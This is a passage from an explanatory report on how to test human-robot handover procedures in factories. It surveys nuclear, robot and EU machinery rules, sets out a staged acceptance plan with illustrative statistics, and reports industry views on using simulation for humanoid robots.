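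The designers set acceptance criteria before the tests, then measure plant behavior, crew performance, and the operators' understanding and workload. The participants should not come from the design team, and the tests should include both the smallest permitted crew and a normal one. If a crew fails to meet a criterion, the designers have to find the cause and address it.

The second premise requires this kind of evidence. But NUREG-0711 is guidance for reviewers rather than a law, and a factory would find parts of it hard to adopt. Nuclear operators are licensed and train regularly in simulators, while a factory may hire temporary workers who start the next morning. A power company can also afford a full copy of its control room.

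### Rules for industrial robots and humanoids

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has separate parts on the robot and the complete robot cell. It requires a risk assessment and tests of the safety functions, such as stopping the arm in time. Where a robot may touch people, engineers measure the force and pressure of the contact. But the standard does not require a representative group of workers to carry out the whole procedure. If the risk assessment did not identify the conflict between the light and the card, a cell could pass every force measurement and still drop the bracket.

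The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Where relevant, autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must communicate their planned actions in a way operators can understand. The regulation does not prescribe a rehearsal to show that the machines do this. An independent body must assess some safety functions based on self-evolving machine learning, but this too is an assessment of the product.

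The regulation also makes anyone who substantially modifies a machine take on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. This threshold is too high for deciding when to repeat a rehearsal. A planned software update would not meet it, nor would having one worker serve two robot arms, but either change could make people respond too late.

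Cutting the power stops a robot arm bolted to the floor, but it can make a two-legged humanoid robot fall on someone. An emergency stop for a humanoid is therefore a joint procedure, because people need to know where the robot may fall. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or social questions.

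| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Do they require a test of the joint procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force, amended in March 2026 | Partly: valet-parking tests include hand-over, take-over and override |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted in June 2026 | They cover control transitions, but leave much of the choice of evidence to the safety case |
| NUREG-0711 | US review guidance | Yes, with real crews in a simulator |
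| ISO 10218:2025 | Published standard | No: the tests concern the machine and its safeguards |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | No: it sets requirements for the machine and its interface |
| ISO 25785-1 for robots that balance | In development | Not settled |

A factory that follows only the robot rules may therefore have good evidence about its machine and very little about the handover. It also has to test the joint procedure.

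### An acceptance plan for the bracket handover

The designers first list the serious outcomes: the bracket falls, the arm exceeds the permitted contact force, or the arm moves off while a hand is caught in the gripper. They also set the number of tests and the conditions for passing. The figures below are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated search | The search varies the worker's errors and speed and the machine's delays over 20,000 runs, then repeats this on a copy with five planted flaws | It finds all five planted flaws, but no serious outcome in the actual design that takes two human errors or fewer |
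| 2. Machine tests | Engineers measure the real arm's delay, grip and stopping distance with the two-kilogram bracket | Every value is within the range that the search covered |
| 3. Sessions with staff | 60 workers from all shifts use the virtual arm and a real, tracked bracket; each meets one false pull and one restart | No serious outcome, and at least 57 workers complete the first handover without help |
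| 4. Supervised trial | 12 workers do 1,000 handovers on the real line at reduced speed, while an observer holds a stop button | No serious outcome, and waiting times similar to those in stage 3 |
| 5. Limited first use | One station runs for three months with one arm per worker | No serious outcome, and no unexplained near misses |

Fixing the conditions in advance prevents the designers from explaining away a bad result. After sixty clean sessions, the failure rate could still be 5%, which is a good reason to allow no serious outcome in stage 3. But under this strict condition, a procedure that would fail only one worker in 200 still has a 26% chance of failing the stage.

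After a failure, the plan should require the designers to find and repair the cause before they repeat the stage, and to count the failed attempt in the final report. Otherwise, they could keep recruiting another 60 people and trying again, without changing anything, until the procedure passed by chance. A procedure that fails one worker in 50 has a 30% chance of passing the first time, but a 65% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

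The supervised trial cannot show that drops are rare enough. Even if all 1,000 handovers were independent, a trial with no drops would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 1.5 dropped brackets a day on a line with 500 handovers a day. The designers can reduce the harm from a drop by putting a padded shelf under the handover point. But the shelf changes the layout, and a hand could get trapped between it and the arm, so it has to be in place before the rehearsals begin.

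During limited first use, the arm handles only this bracket, and the software changes only if the new version passes the recorded scenarios. One serious outcome stops the handovers at once. The person who decides when to restart them should not be responsible for the production target.

The designers then turn incidents into new scenarios. Suppose a worker in thick gloves pulls too weakly, and the arm starts to take the bracket back while the worker is still holding it. The designers first try to reproduce this in simulation. If they succeed, they can vary the gloves and the strength of the pull, repair the procedure and rerun all the scenarios. If they can't reproduce it, the simulation is missing something important about the release, and the earlier passes for that step are much weaker evidence that it works.

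### Humanoid robots in factories

Companies that sell humanoid robots and simulation software describe a similar sequence, though they focus mostly on the machine. Exame (2026) interviewed Daniel Scuzzarello, a vice-president at Siemens, which sells digital twins of factories. He said robots should work first in simulation, then with real equipment under controlled conditions, with human supervision where necessary. He added that failures in operation should be fed back into the virtual model.

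Siemens tried a humanoid called HMND 01 Alpha at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, where it moved goods next to existing production systems. The developers had first built and tested the robot's behaviour in simulation. The trial shows that factories have begun testing such robots, but without a failure rate or an account of what nearby workers did, it is little evidence about joint procedures. Scuzzarello described most current uses as tests and integration work.

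A Foxconn manager told TechTarget that a laboratory with five real robots could simulate 5,000 or 10,000. That is useful for training and for finding faults, but all the copies share the same simulated physics, so an error in the simulated friction will affect every one. Nvidia is developing Halos, a framework for testing and monitoring robots before and during use, according to Business Report. The article describes the company's aims and does not report trial results.

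Scuzzarello's most impressive figure comes from PepsiCo, which used a digital twin to plan factory changes and, he said, identified up to 90% of potential problems before any physical work. The project did not involve humanoids, and the percentage is hard to interpret because calculating it requires knowing the total number of problems, including those nobody found.

Some people in the industry doubt that tests under favourable conditions prove much. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that companies expect humanoids to work without safety cages within 18 months, although the standards are far from ready. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that robots need to keep learning from unexpected situations and failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Cass is right that a polished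 demonstration does not show how a robot will handle rare and confusing situations.

The remaining dispute is over how many physical trials simulation can replace. The case for replacing many of them is strong when the trials are dangerous or expensive. TechTarget reported that Rev Lebaredian of Nvidia said at his company's conference that developers cannot collect all the information they need in the physical world for these reasons. But Scuzzarello, who also sells simulation, said there was no reliable way to guarantee that it would cover every situation on a factory floor.

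Both positions are reasonable, because a physical trial tests both the robot and the simulation's predictions. Simulation can replace much of the robot testing, but it cannot show whether its own predictions match reality. A manufacturer with years of matching results for one kind of arm may need only a few physical trials for each new version, chosen where the predictions are least certain. A humanoid that has just begun to work near people has no such record, so an early physical trial should include an emergency stop with padded dummies standing where its co-workers would be.
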